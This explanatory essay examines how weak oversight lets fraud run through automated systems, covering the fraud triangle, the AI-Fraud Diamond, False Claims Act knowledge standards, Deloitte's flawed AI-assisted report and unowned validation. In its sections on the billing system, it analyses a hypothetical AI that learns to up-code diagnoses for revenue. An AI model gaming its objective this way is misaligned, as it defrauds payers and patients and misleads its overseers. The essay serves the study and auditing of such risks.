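# How organisations leave room for AI-assisted fraud: unchecked outputs, missing oversight and the normalisation of misuse

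## The fraud triangle and the claim about automated systems

Fraud means deceiving someone for gain or to cause loss, either knowingly or with a state of mind that the law treats as equivalent. Most research on fraud inside organisations concerns employees who cheat their employer, such as a bookkeeper who pays an invented supplier. Organisations now give some of the same work to AI systems, which sort invoices, score loan applications and code medical bills. Deception can happen through these systems too, and it is less obvious who should notice it.

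In *The AI-Fraud Diamond* (2025), Zweers, Dey and Bhaumik of the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences argue that fraud through an automated system can continue unchecked when no department is clearly responsible for reviewing the system's outputs and no procedure requires anyone to justify them. They add that the organisation may come to treat the misuse as normal. Their argument extends the fraud triangle, a model that grew out of prison interviews in the 1940s and explains fraud by pressure, opportunity and rationalisation.

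### Cressey's embezzlers

The American sociologist Donald Cressey wanted to know why people in positions of financial trust steal. Over two years he interviewed about 65 men in the Illinois state prison at Joliet, 20 at Chino in California and 40 in the federal penitentiary at Terre Haute, Indiana (Cressey, 1952, *Application and Verification of the Differential Association Theory*). All of them had accepted a position of trust in good faith and then abused it. Most embezzlers fit that description, and so did some men convicted of forgery or mail fraud.

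The main results appeared in 1953 in the book *Other People's Money*. Its hypothesis is that people in positions of trust steal when three conditions are met. They "conceive of themselves as having a financial problem which is non-sharable", as quoted in AGA's *The Fraud Triangle*. They see that they can solve the problem secretly by abusing their position. And they can describe the act to themselves in words that let them still see themselves as trustworthy. Cressey called such words "verbalizations", and the typical one was "borrowing". Some of the men had "borrowed" for long periods without, by their own reckoning, taking more than they could repay, and did not think of themselves as criminals in any sense.

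Cressey had also expected to find that the men learned their methods from other criminals, but he had to drop the idea. They stole, and hid the theft, with skills they used in their jobs. One accountant said that accounting courses teach students how to detect embezzlement, and that "you sort of absorb it". All but one of the men thought that anyone in the same post could have done the same thing just as easily, though many added that their scheme had worked because they got on well with the people who were supposed to check on them.

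Everyone Cressey spoke to had already stolen, so they had all had an opportunity, and the interviews cannot show how many people with the same access and the same troubles stayed honest. Later interviews also cast doubt on the part about secret problems. Klenowski and Copes (2013), in *Looking Back at Other People's Money*, repeated the exercise with 25 men in US federal prisons for occupational crimes, and about half mentioned no problem that they could not share. But Klenowski and Copes did find strong evidence for self-justifying talk.

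### How three findings became a triangle

Cressey never used the phrase "fraud triangle", as Tickner and Button (2021) note in *Deconstructing the origins of Cressey's Fraud Triangle*. They trace two of the three factors to an earlier study of embezzlement, published by Svend Riemer in 1941. Albrecht's work largely popularised the name around 1991, according to Moore and Pope (2026) in *The Political Dimension in White Collar Crime and Financial Crises*. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, the American accounting profession wrote the three elements into its auditing standard on fraud, SAS 99. The standard covers the idea in a single paragraph, according to IRMI's *Seek the Symptoms of Fraud*. That paragraph begins by stating that three conditions are generally present when fraud occurs.

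The meaning of opportunity has changed over time. For Cressey, it was the embezzler's realisation that a private problem could be solved in secret. Lokanan (2015), in *Challenges to the fraud triangle*, shows that the accounting literature came to treat it as weak internal control, which an auditor can look for without knowing what anyone is thinking. The usual definition includes both senses, describing opportunity as the set of conditions that let someone commit fraud and expect it to go undetected or unpunished. Pressure is whatever gives the person a motive, and rationalisation is the reasoning that makes the fraud acceptable to them before they commit it.

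An ordinary bank theft illustrates the three elements of the fraud triangle. Joseph Wells, who founded the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), describes it in *Why Employees Commit Fraud* (Journal of Accountancy, 2001). McKinley, a bank's chief financial officer, had invested all his savings in a tractor dealership, along with money borrowed from the bank. The investment went bad. He was under pressure because admitting the loss would have meant telling the bank's president that he could not manage his own money.

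McKinley's job gave him the opportunity. He reviewed other employees' journal entries (the individual records that move sums between accounts) and could also make entries himself. Apart from the regulators and the external auditors, nobody saw the numbers after him. So he moved money from a busy clearing account into his personal account, then covered the gap with a second entry that recorded the sum as consulting or advertising. He took $150,000 in just over a year. The external auditors missed it because the amount was too small to matter to the bank's accounts as a whole. He was caught after a customer paid the same $6,000 note twice and McKinley banked the second cheque. When the customer rang to complain, McKinley was out and the internal auditor took the call.

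There is no record of how McKinley rationalised his actions. The Minnesota Office of the State Auditor's *The "Fraud Triangle"* lists some common rationalisations, including "I'll pay the money back". Rationalisation, the third element of the triangle, fairly often has to be inferred like this because it doesn't show up in the books.

The triangle has many critics. Morales, Gendron and Guénin-Paracini (2014), in *The construction of the risky individual and vigilant organization*, argue that its users see fraud as a matter of weak individual morals, which the organisation must monitor, and so overlook causes in politics and the wider economy. Other writers have tried to improve the model by adding elements. Wolfe and Hermanson added "capability" in 2004 and called the result the fraud diamond, so the diamond of 2025 is the second of that name. Moore and Pope cite a review in which 27 of 33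 studies found support for all three elements of the triangle. They also observe that the triangle is mostly used to describe past frauds, and that its value for predicting or preventing fraud is still in doubt.

### Internal control, validation and oversight

Internal controls are the arrangements that stop one person from cheating or making a mistake without anyone else finding out. The basic rule is to divide responsibility. Whoever keeps the books should not also hold the money, so that a thief needs either a partner or an inattentive colleague. Approval of large payments and surprise audits are also controls. A control can be missing, or someone with enough authority can override it, as McKinley did. Auditors expect controls to give only reasonable assurance, and a determined person can get round most of them.

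Three more terms are needed to discuss automated systems. *Validation* is checking whether a system's outputs are correct and suitable for how they are used. It is different from checking that the system runs. An IT department could confirm that invoice software runs all day without an error even if the software put every invoice in the wrong category. To validate the software, someone has to take a batch of invoices, read the contracts and see whether the categories are right. *Oversight* means that a person or body with the authority to intervene asks whether anyone did that check and what they did about the mistakes. A *justification requirement* is a procedure that obliges someone to give reasons for an output, a setting or an approval to a person who can reject those reasons.

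The best-known figures on how much missing controls matter in practice come from the ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), which covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigators attributed more than half of the cases to missing or overridden controls. The typical fraud ran for 12 months before anyone detected it. Victims with anti-fraud controls lost less and found out sooner, though this is a correlation, and organisations with good controls probably differ from the rest in other ways too. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Most of the tips came from employees, and almost a third from suppliers and customers.

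These numbers don't settle the question about AI, for two reasons. First, the cases are all frauds against the employer, who has a strong incentive to find them. Second, opportunity may not be the main cause. In the article that tells McKinley's story, Wells also describes an older survey in which Hollinger and Clark found that a third of 12,000 employees had stolen from work. They concluded that theft had more to do with dissatisfaction than with opportunity.

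### The AI-Fraud Diamond

Zweers and colleagues keep the three elements of the triangle but apply them to the organisation instead of the individual. Pressure comes from targets and market expectations. A lender, for example, might set its loan system to rate risky applicants as safe so that growth looks better to investors. Rationalisation becomes a shared account in which managers call a misleading system "performance optimization" or an unavoidable side effect of a competitive market, which lets everyone involved keep thinking well of themselves. Opportunity comes from a gap in governance, where a company adopts AI before setting up internal audit, clear roles or channels for review.

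They add a fourth condition to these, technical opacity, which is the difficulty of seeing how an AI system reached its output. Opportunity, as they use the term, means that people fail to check. Opacity means that even people who do check cannot tell whether a wrong output came from a fault or from someone's manipulation.

Zweers and colleagues intend the diamond as a tool for auditors. An audit of an AI system usually examines outcomes, such as accuracy or bias. They want auditors to also do what they call diagnosis, and to map the conditions under which fraud could happen before there is any sign of it. Auditors would ask whether someone could interfere with the system unnoticed or without needing permission, what incentives shaped the way the company uses it, and how the developers justified their decisions.

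They use the word fraud loosely in places. They define fraud in AI systems as intentional misuse, but they also count a medical billing system that learns by itself to exaggerate diagnoses because exaggerated claims bring in more money. Whether an output that no one intended can be fraud depends on what intent the law requires. The invoice example avoids this difficulty because someone in it sets the system up to cheat.

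The researchers acknowledge that the evidence for the diamond is thin. They interviewed four people with backgrounds at two of the Big Four, the firms that dominate auditing worldwide. Three worked there at the time: a consultant in fraud risk, a senior director who dealt with "soft controls" such as culture and behaviour, and a senior associate in finance. The fourth was a former auditor doing doctoral research on IT auditing. The interviews were semi-structured, so the interviewers asked everyone the same core questions but could follow up on unexpected answers.

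All four said that fraud is getting harder to detect as systems grow more complex. One pointed out that auditors check only a sample of transactions. Another asked, "Is the system even built to allow us to detect it?" They complained that financial auditors know too little about IT, and they disagreed about whether opacity is separate from opportunity. The senior director suggested breaking opacity down into plain audit questions, largely about who is responsible for what, such as who controls the model, whether its logic is documented and whether anyone can verify the results.

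This is useful as informed opinion about a model. Zweers and colleagues interviewed four people and do not claim that they represent the profession. They also state that nobody has yet tried the diamond in a real audit. The interviewees offered views and general experience, but no documented case of a company where fraud ran through an AI system because nobody was responsible for checking it.

### The invoice example

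The central claim rests on an example only a few sentences long. A company deliberately configures an AI system to reclassify invoices or interpret contract terms in a way that benefits the company and breaches the law or the contract. No department or individual is clearly responsible for validating the outputs, and internal procedures do not require regular oversight or justification, so the fraud can continue.

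In a hypothetical example, a company's contracts pay suppliers more for urgent repairs than for routine ones, and software reads each invoice to decide which rate applies. A manager under orders to cut costs has the settings changed so that doubtful cases, and many clearly urgent ones, are classified as routine. The company then underpays its suppliers slightly on thousands of invoices without anyone having to lie again.

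Each department does its own job properly, but nobody acts as the validator, who would have compared the categories with the contracts. The purchasing department signed the contracts but no longer sees the invoices. Accounts payable sees the invoices and pays according to the software's output. The IT department maintains the software but has never read the contracts. An internal auditor who compares a sample of payments with the categories in the system finds that they match, because the payments follow from the categories. The manager also did not have to explain the new setting to anyone who could have refused it.

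This differs from McKinley's theft in ways that affect how far the older research applies. The company gains and outsiders lose, so the people best placed to check have less reason to do so. The motive is not something anyone has to hide, and the whole department may have seen the cost target on a slide. A single decision also produces the false result repeatedly, whereas McKinley had to make new entries each time and risk discovery with each one. However, the scheme underpays thousands of suppliers who might complain, which is a weakness because many frauds are discovered through tips. The original example omits this weakness.

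### The claim in four steps

Taken apart, the argument runs as follows.

1. Organisations deploy AI systems without assigning anyone to validate the outputs and without requiring anyone to give reasons for them.
2. Fraudulent outputs then continue unchecked.
3. The opportunity for fraud is therefore institutional, not technical.
4. Over time the misuse may become normal within the organisation.

Step 1 is a factual claim about how organisations behave. Zweers and colleagues write that it happens "in many cases" but give no count. A survey in the ACFE's *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026), published with the software vendor SAS, gives a hint that they may be right. Three quarters of respondents called bias or unfairness in AI models an important factor in deciding whether to adopt the technology, but only 18% worked for organisations that test their models for it. Bias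 is only one of the things a validator would check, so the survey doesn't measure how many organisations have nobody responsible for validation. It does show that people can consider a check important even when their organisation doesn't carry it out.

Step 2 is about cause and effect, and the paper claims only that fraud "can continue unchecked", which is hard to dispute. Showing that a fraud lasts because nobody checks would need a comparison with organisations where someone did have the job of checking. Cressey's prisoners are a reason for caution about this stronger claim, since they got past people whose role was to check them.

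The third step is a judgement about what causes the opportunity for fraud, and it affects the remedy. If the cause is institutional, a company can remove the opportunity by changing who is responsible for what, without replacing the software. Zweers and colleagues firmly attribute opportunity to failures of governance "rather than any inherent quality of the technology". But they also hold that opacity can hide fraud even in well-governed organisations, so the third step depends on distinguishing opacity from poor governance.

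Step 4 has the least evidence behind it. The paper raises it only as a possibility, in one sentence about gaps in governance and in a similar passage about rationalisation, which suggests that excuses may become part of a company's language and workflows until people stop questioning them. It cites no study at either point, and the interviews did not test the idea. Their five themes were fraud in complex systems, the limits of the triangle, opacity as a risk, opinions of the diamond and the difficulty of putting it to use. None of these covers how people's attitude to a misuse changes over the years. A single interview with an auditor would be a poor way to study that change anyway, since it would take records from inside an organisation or researchers who stayed long enough to observe it.

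## When a false output counts as fraud

Suppose the software in the invoice example labels an emergency repair as routine, so the supplier is underpaid. The label is part of a fraud only if someone used it to mislead the supplier and had a guilty state of mind. The same invoice could result from an error, if the software misread a smudged date, or from negligence, if the IT department skipped a test that any careful department would have run. The company might also have decided to stop paying the urgent rate and written to tell its suppliers. That breaks the contract, and the suppliers can sue, but nobody has deceived them.

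The hardest part of proving fraud is usually showing that someone knew the output was false. The contract and the repair record are enough to show that the label is wrong, but showing what a manager believed at the time takes emails, witnesses or a confession.

### Intent in the AI-Fraud Diamond

Zweers and colleagues define AI fraud as intentional misuse, but they write in the same paper's abstract that AI-enabled deception "may not involve clear human intent" and can arise from opaque models, flawed training data or unregulated use. Taken literally, the two statements conflict, though each is defensible.

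Zweers and colleagues worry that opacity hides the difference between a fault and manipulation. That worry only makes sense if a fault is not fraud, which supports requiring intent. Without that requirement, it is also hard to say where fraud stops. They list Amazon's recruitment software, which put women at a disadvantage, among their examples of "harmful and fraudulent outcomes", but later treat it as a case of unintentional bias. They also count an employee's use of an unapproved AI tool as fraud if it gets round internal controls and exposes the company to data breaches. This breaks the rules, but the employee may not have deceived anyone for gain.

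The argument for dropping intent as a requirement is that auditors would otherwise miss some harmful systems. One team chooses the training data, another sets the target and a separate company buys the product, so there may be nobody who planned to cheat. An auditor who looks only for a plan could pass a system that overcharges people every day. The word "clear" may also matter, since intent can exist and still be impossible to trace.

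The two positions are compatible if we distinguish making an output false from knowing that it is false. For a false output to count as fraud, someone must have known it was false, or avoided finding out, and let it reach people who would rely on it, even if nobody tampered with the model. Zweers and colleagues come close to this when they describe a billing system that commits fraud "without any direct human manipulation", which leaves open what the humans knew. American law on false claims addresses that question in some detail.

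### What "knowingly" means in the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act is a US law that applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money. Private citizens can sue under it on the government's behalf. A company that loses pays three times the government's loss, plus civil penalties. Under the U.S. Code, people act knowingly if they have actual knowledge of the information, or if they act in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of whether it is true. The government doesn't have to prove a specific intent to defraud.

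In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court settled whose beliefs count. Medicare and Medicaid, two public health insurance programmes, often cap what they pay for a drug at the pharmacy's "usual and customary" charge to the public. The people who sued said the pharmacy chains SuperValu and Safeway offered discounts for years but reported their higher retail prices. There was evidence that the companies thought they should have reported the discounted prices. A lower court ruled that this did not matter, because a reasonable person could have read "usual and customary" to mean the retail prices.

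The justices unanimously disagreed. They focused on what the defendant believed when it submitted the claim, so a company cannot defend itself with an interpretation that someone else might honestly have held but it did not. Under their definitions, a defendant has actual knowledge if it is aware that the claim is false. It is deliberately ignorant if it is aware of a substantial risk that the claim is false and intentionally avoids checking. It acts with reckless disregard if it is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the claim is false and submits it anyway.

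All of these require the defendant to be aware of at least a risk, which a merely careless person may not be. In other areas of law, a person can be reckless for running a risk "so obvious that it should have been known", even without noticing it. The Court left open whether this "objective" recklessness is enough under the False Claims Act, as the law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *Is There FCA Objective Recklessness* (2024). The question matters a great deal for automated systems, where the most likely defence is that nobody thought about the outputs.

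The plaintiffs in the SuperValu case won on the question of state of mind but received no payout, because the jury at the trial that followed found that the government had suffered no damages (Law360, 2026).

### A system set to cheat

The manager in the invoice example had the settings changed so that clearly urgent repairs would count as routine. The False Claims Act would not apply, because the money belonged to private suppliers. But the Supreme Court noted that the Act's definition largely follows the older common law of fraud, under which the test is whether the person honestly believed the statement. A manager who knew the repairs were urgent did not honestly believe they were routine.

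The manager's best defence would be that the contracts never define "urgent". By the reasoning in SuperValu, that helps only if the manager actually read the contracts that way. An unclear term can lead to an honest dispute about payment, but someone who knows what the term means can also use it as an excuse. The software's settings would look identical in both cases, so an investigator would need to find out why the manager changed them and whether anyone tried to keep the suppliers from noticing.

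A company can also deceive someone without writing anything untrue. The D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington, gave the example of a company that agrees to supply the government with 91-octane gasoline and knowingly delivers 87. The monthly invoice form requires only the amount of gasoline supplied, which the company reports accurately. The judges wrote that the invoice is still a false claim if the octane level was a material requirement of the contract, meaning one that mattered to the decision to pay. They required both materiality and knowledge so that ordinary breaches of contract would not become fraud cases.

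### The billing system that teaches itself

Zweers and colleagues describe a medical billing system that learns without instruction to "up-code", meaning it chooses a billing code for a more serious diagnosis than the patient has. They call the result "algorithmic fraud".

For the first weeks, the fraud label seems wrong. If nobody at the provider is aware that the claims are false, or of any serious risk that they are, the claims are errors, however large the sums. Suppose that in March an employee compares 50 patient files with their codes, finds that a third of the diagnoses are exaggerated, and tells the head of billing, who does nothing. The claims submitted in April are fraudulent, even though the software has not changed. The February claims are still errors, because fraud depends on what the provider believed when it submitted each claim. An automated system submits new claims every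 day, so the question of what its owner believes arises again with every batch.

The example also leaves out whoever decided what the software should learn from. A developer who rewards a system for approved claims and revenue, with no penalty for a wrong diagnosis, may well foresee that it will exaggerate diagnoses. If the developer warns the provider and the provider starts using the system anyway, a court could find reckless disregard from the first day. If neither of them foresaw the problem, they were probably negligent. Inflated diagnoses have already led to False Claims Act cases, including the one Kaiser Permanente settled, and the motive for inflating them is much the same whether a person or a program picks the code.

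### Deloitte's false references

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, one of the Big Four accounting firms, to review whether an IT system that helps enforce the conditions on welfare payments was working as intended. Deloitte's job was therefore itself a kind of validation. The price was A$439,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

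Deloitte delivered the final report in July 2025. On 22 August a journalist emailed the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on behalf of a welfare academic who had found references to works that did not exist. The emails are in the department's *Documents released under FOI* (2025), published under freedom of information law. Two of the invented works were books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that she had never written them. A third reference gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney and, according to the academic, cited it for a point it does not make.

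Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released. The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. At the end of the project, the team also used it for two publishing tasks, shortening a summary of a court case and completing and formatting the citations. They gave the software their full source list and draft references and asked it to complete the references according to a style guide, but it got some of them wrong.

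Deloitte wrote that its staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors, but missed others. Six weeks later, in a letter to the head of the department, its chief executive apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both statements can be true if the team reviewed the output, but not in the way the firm's own rules required.

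The False Claims Act does not apply to the Australian case, but its definitions help in judging whether it was fraud. The references were false and Deloitte received money for the report. Nothing in the published letters suggests that anyone at Deloitte knew in July that the books did not exist, and a team that reviewed the output was not avoiding the truth altogether. Reckless disregard is harder to rule out. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had trained everyone on the team in the limits of the technology and the importance of checking all outputs against the sources. That is evidence of care by the firm, but it also means the team knew about the risk. Still, people can know that a tool makes mistakes and honestly believe that it has formatted a list of real sources correctly. On the public evidence, negligence is the better description. According to the Australian Greens,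 whose senators had questioned them, Finance officials called the conduct "troubling" but did not go as far as "unethical" (*Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, 2025).

Deloitte and the department also disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Deloitte maintained that its corrections changed none of the findings. The department replied that it had paid the last instalment for a report of professional quality and asked for A$97,587 back, which Deloitte refunded.

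Even if the errors in the report were honest mistakes, each statement Deloitte later made to the government has to be judged separately, because by then the firm knew that something was wrong. HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* reports that on 22 August the firm wrote that the problems were "limited to the footnotes and reference list only". A fabricated quotation from a court case then came to light. On 2 September Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client of the cause of the errors. The client objected in writing that Deloitte had never told it that AI was to blame, and asked the firm to correct the statement. The letters do not show that Deloitte's later statements were worse than careless.

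### The manager who prefers not to look

In the billing software example, suppose two doctors tell the head of billing that the codes look too severe. The head of billing then cancels a review of patient files due the following month, and the claims keep going out. This is deliberate ignorance in the Supreme Court's sense, because the head of billing knows of the risk and intentionally decides not to check. It is still deliberate ignorance if the head of billing never learns that any claim was false.

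Small changes to the story can change whether it counts as fraud. If the review was delayed because half the team was ill, nobody decided to avoid the truth. But the head of billing still knew what the doctors had said and kept submitting claims, which could be reckless disregard. If the doctors had never complained and the head of billing had never wondered about the codes, nobody would have been aware of any risk, so there would be no fraud unless courts accept objective recklessness.

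An outsider would struggle to tell these versions apart. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Supreme Court Holds That False Claims Act Requires Subjective Inquiry* (2023), predicted that having to allege conscious disregard could be "an insurmountable barrier" for people who do not know how a company assesses its risks. The barrier is lower for insiders. Troy Sheldon, a former senior manager at the drug company Forest Laboratories, sued the company over the prices it had reported for a government rebate scheme. In March 2026 the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, let the suit go ahead, as Sidley reports in *Fourth Circuit Highlights Tougher Path to Dismissal of FCA Cases Post-SuperValu*. The court described the test as whether the defendant believed the claim was false or "was substantially aware of the risk" that it was (Fourth Circuit, 2026). A supplier who is paid slightly too little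 on each invoice lacks a senior manager's knowledge of the company.

### When each employee knows only a part

In each example so far, somebody has known enough to be suspicious. In the invoice example without the scheming manager, perhaps nobody does. Purchasing knows that the contracts pay more for urgent work, the maintenance crew knows which repairs were urgent, and accounts payable knows that the software labelled them routine. Together, these facts show that the company is underpaying, but it is disputed whether the company "knows" this.

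The D.C. Circuit faced this question in the case that the gasoline example comes from. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had hired Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) for advice on recycling radioactive material. SAIC promised to have no conflicts of interest, but other parts of the firm worked with companies that stood to gain from the recycling. The trial judge told the jury to treat the knowledge of all employees "as if it was added together". If that combined knowledge gave a reasonably complete picture of false claims, the jury could find that SAIC had acted knowingly. The jury found against SAIC, which owed about $6.5 million under the Act after the damages were tripled and penalties added.

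The appeals court threw out that part of the judgment. The judges reasoned that, under the pooled test, a jury could find fraud even if no single person knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if SAIC had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. That would turn a failure of communication into fraud, when Congress had not wanted to punish honest mistakes or "mere negligence" and had placed only a "limited duty to inquire" on contractors. The court upheld the finding that SAIC had broken its contract, a finding that did not require a guilty state of mind.

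The argument for pooling knowledge is that companies could otherwise escape the law by splitting up the facts. Another appeals court accepted this argument in 1987, when it held that an instruction to pool knowledge was necessary in a criminal case against the Bank of New England. The D.C. Circuit replied that the prosecution in that case still had to prove wrongful intent by specific employees. It also said Congress had already dealt with companies splitting up knowledge in 1986, when it added deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard to the Act to cover what a Senate report called "ostrich-like" conduct in large corporations. The judges knew of no federal appeals court that had applied the pooled test to the Act.

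The court rejected the pooled test, but the case could still be proved in other ways. The court explained that it would have been enough if some employees knew about both the contract and the conflicting work, and knew or recklessly failed to know that SAIC was breaking a requirement that mattered. Some of the trial evidence suggested that some employees did.

### Whether a missing validator is enough

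A company may have no person or department with the duty, ability and authority to check a system's outputs. If it then sends out thousands of false claims, can that gap itself count as the guilty state of mind required for fraud?

The D.C. Circuit wrote that a contractor may show deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard if its structure prevented it from learning that its claims were false. A company that automates its billing and assigns nobody to compare the codes with the patient files has that kind of structure. It also profits as long as the mistakes run in its favour. Executives know that software makes mistakes, so it is fair to ask why they checked that payments arrived but didn't check that the claims were true.

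There are good reasons to say no. Companies often leave a job unassigned because each department assumes another is doing it, and Congress meant to exclude that kind of confusion. The law has also changed since 2010. The D.C. Circuit then treated reckless disregard as "aggravated gross negligence", which a jury might find in a badly organised company without asking what any particular person thought, but SuperValu requires awareness of the risk. A general awareness that software can fail is probably not enough, as it probably wasn't in Deloitte's case, because that standard would make almost every user of AI reckless.

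The second argument seems stronger as the law stands, but it protects a company only while the lack of checking is unintentional. Suppose two hospitals use the same billing software and nobody at either checks its output. At the first, the subject has never come up. At the second, the compliance officer told the board that one code in ten was wrong and asked for money to hire a reviewer, but the board refused and carried on billing. Only the second board was conscious of a substantial risk, and the lack of a reviewer there is useful evidence of what it chose not to find out.

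This narrows what Zweers and colleagues can claim. Where nobody checks an AI system and nobody suspects it, the errors continue, but the facts do not support calling them fraud. The objection does not apply to their invoice example, where the lack of a validator explains why nobody stops a deliberate scheme. Awkwardly, a company whose managers never think about the outputs is safer from an accusation of fraud than one whose managers look into them and then hesitate. The UK offence of failure to prevent fraud reduces that advantage by making large organisations answer for their procedures, although someone connected with the organisation must still have committed a fraud.

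## Validation that no one owns

No one owns validation when no single person or department has the duty, ability and authority to check a system's outputs. A large company probably employs somebody who could spot a wrong output and somebody else who could order a correction, but if checking is neither person's job, the wrong output goes out anyway.

### Duty, ability and authority

A person has the duty to validate an output if checking it is part of their job and someone can ask whether they did it. They have the ability if they have the skill, the time and access to the evidence, which for the invoice software means the contracts and repair records. They have the authority if they are allowed to demand that evidence and to hold back or correct an output that fails.

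Any one of these can be missing on its own. Suppose the head of purchasing in the invoice example wrote the repair contracts, has time to read invoices and could get a wrong category corrected with one email, but has no duty to check. The company could fix this by changing a job description, though it may not notice the problem, because a competent person is so obviously available.

Hospitals often lack the ability to validate AI tools, so they count on doctors to catch mistakes and ignore bad advice. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 experts, most of them in the United States, and many doubted that doctors could do this. Few doctors know how the models work or have time to assess them. A legal expert compared relying on doctors in this way to a soccer team sending everyone off the field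 except the goalie. Doctors and nurses also see patients one at a time. One interviewee imagined several nurses who each see a tool fail for the same kind of patient, months apart, and each take it for a one-off.

Some senior managers lack the authority to halt an AI deployment. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) cites a report by the audit firm Schellman in which 42% of organisations gave authority over AI governance to a single role, typically the chief information officer. That person often could not halt a deployment. A chief information officer without this power could discover the underpaid suppliers and write a memo about them, but could not stop the software from underpaying them again.

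In some fields, regulators require someone to be responsible for validation. One expert told Owens and colleagues that US hospital laboratories must appoint a director and validate each test locally, even if the national regulator has already approved it. A test that works at Stanford still needs monitoring when another hospital adopts it. Bank supervisors have similar expectations for financial models.

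### Many hands, responsibility gaps and accountability sinks

Three related ideas also describe organisations in which nobody answers for a bad result, and it is easy to confuse them with unowned validation.

The oldest is the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980) observed that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers in 1996, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-authored, updated her analysis. Nissenbaum found many hands at four levels. No single person at a software company is responsible for every development decision, and separate groups write separate parts of the program. The program then depends on other programs, and it runs on hardware that may itself be at fault. Machine learning adds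 more people, since different groups may choose the data, the type of model and the version that goes into use. Many teams also start from a general-purpose model trained by another company.

Unowned validation differs from the problem of many hands, which concerns whom to blame for something that many people caused. Validation is unowned when nobody has the job of doing it, and this can happen even where only one person did anything wrong. In the invoice example, the manager who ordered the change of settings would be easy to blame once somebody looked. Conversely, a program that hundreds of people built can have an excellent validator.

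In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) proposes that organisations look beyond past culprits and name overseers who will answer for the organisation's structure from now on. Thompson noticed that the people who knew about a defect often had no power to fix it, while those with the power may not have known. Overseers therefore have to be both knowledgeable and independent. These requirements conflict, because much of what an overseer needs to know comes from friends inside the organisation. Thompson also admits the irony of adding overseers when the problem is that too many people are already involved.

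The responsibility gap has a different cause. Matthias explained in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we normally hold the operator responsible for what a machine does, unless it fails to work as specified, in which case we hold the manufacturer responsible. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory does not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagined a self-adjusting elevator that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour and missing an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the building's owner did not choose it. Matthias concluded that in such cases "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them, and that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close the gap.

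A company could have a responsibility gap in this sense even if it were very careful. The invoice example has no such gap, because the manager controlled the settings and anyone with a copy of the contract could have found the false categories. Checking an output is also easier than predicting it. Matthias considered having a human expert verify the results of a program that diagnoses lung cancer, but rejected the idea because the program was meant for places that have no expert. That reason doesn't apply to most companies that automate their invoices, because they employ people who can read a contract.

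The most recent of the three ideas is the accountability sink. In an interview for Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), the writer Dan Davies described it as an arrangement that produces "a decision that nobody seems to have made". The website A Working Library, in discussing Davies's book *The Unaccountability Machine*, gives the example of a hotel executive who cuts the cleaning staff to improve the accounts. A guest later arrives and their room isn't ready. The clerk can offer a voucher but not a room, and the guest has no way to tell the executive what the cuts have done. Davies argues that a sink works only if the person affected by a decision cannot influence the system that made it.

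Unowned validation means that no one inside the organisation checks the output, whereas an accountability sink blocks complaints from outside. If the invoice company has no validator but reads its suppliers' complaints carefully, a single plumber's complaint could expose the scheme. If it instead sends complaints to a call centre whose staff can only read out the category on the screen, it loses the kind of tip that exposes many frauds. Davies adds that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. This is a good reason to require that an owner have authority as well as duty and ability, since the call-centre worker may understand the mistake but be unable to correct it.

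### How companies end up without a validator

Validation can end up with no owner without anyone deciding that it should. Often one department buys the software and another uses it. The buyers examine the product before they sign and then move on. The users see the outputs every day but may never have seen what the vendor promised. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, write that government buyers assess the cost, the vendor's stability and performance under the contract, but not where the model's training data came from or whether anyone can explain its outputs. IT operations, cybersecurity, legal and procurement each have a formal mandate, but none covers how frontline staff use AI tools. Salahuddin and colleagues call this a governance vacuum and blame it on mandates that predate the technology. They based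 their account on existing literature and have not yet tested it with interviews or case studies.

Companies also rely on the vendor's testing for validation, but the vendor usually can't know how every customer's contracts define an urgent repair. A legal expert told Owens and colleagues that developers watch how well a model works at a large academic hospital but have no idea how it works at a small clinic in southern Idaho, where "it's gonna break" without anyone noticing.

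The lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* alleges that Workday's software for screening job applicants rejected people disproportionately by age, race and disability. According to Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, Workday argued that it was only a software provider, while employers assumed that the vendor was handling compliance. In interviews for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, most participants thought that the vendor and the hospital should share responsibility for monitoring, and one warned against leaving vendors "to mark their own homework". Sharing responsibility is reasonable if the contract states who checks what, but otherwise each side can assume that the other has done the checks.

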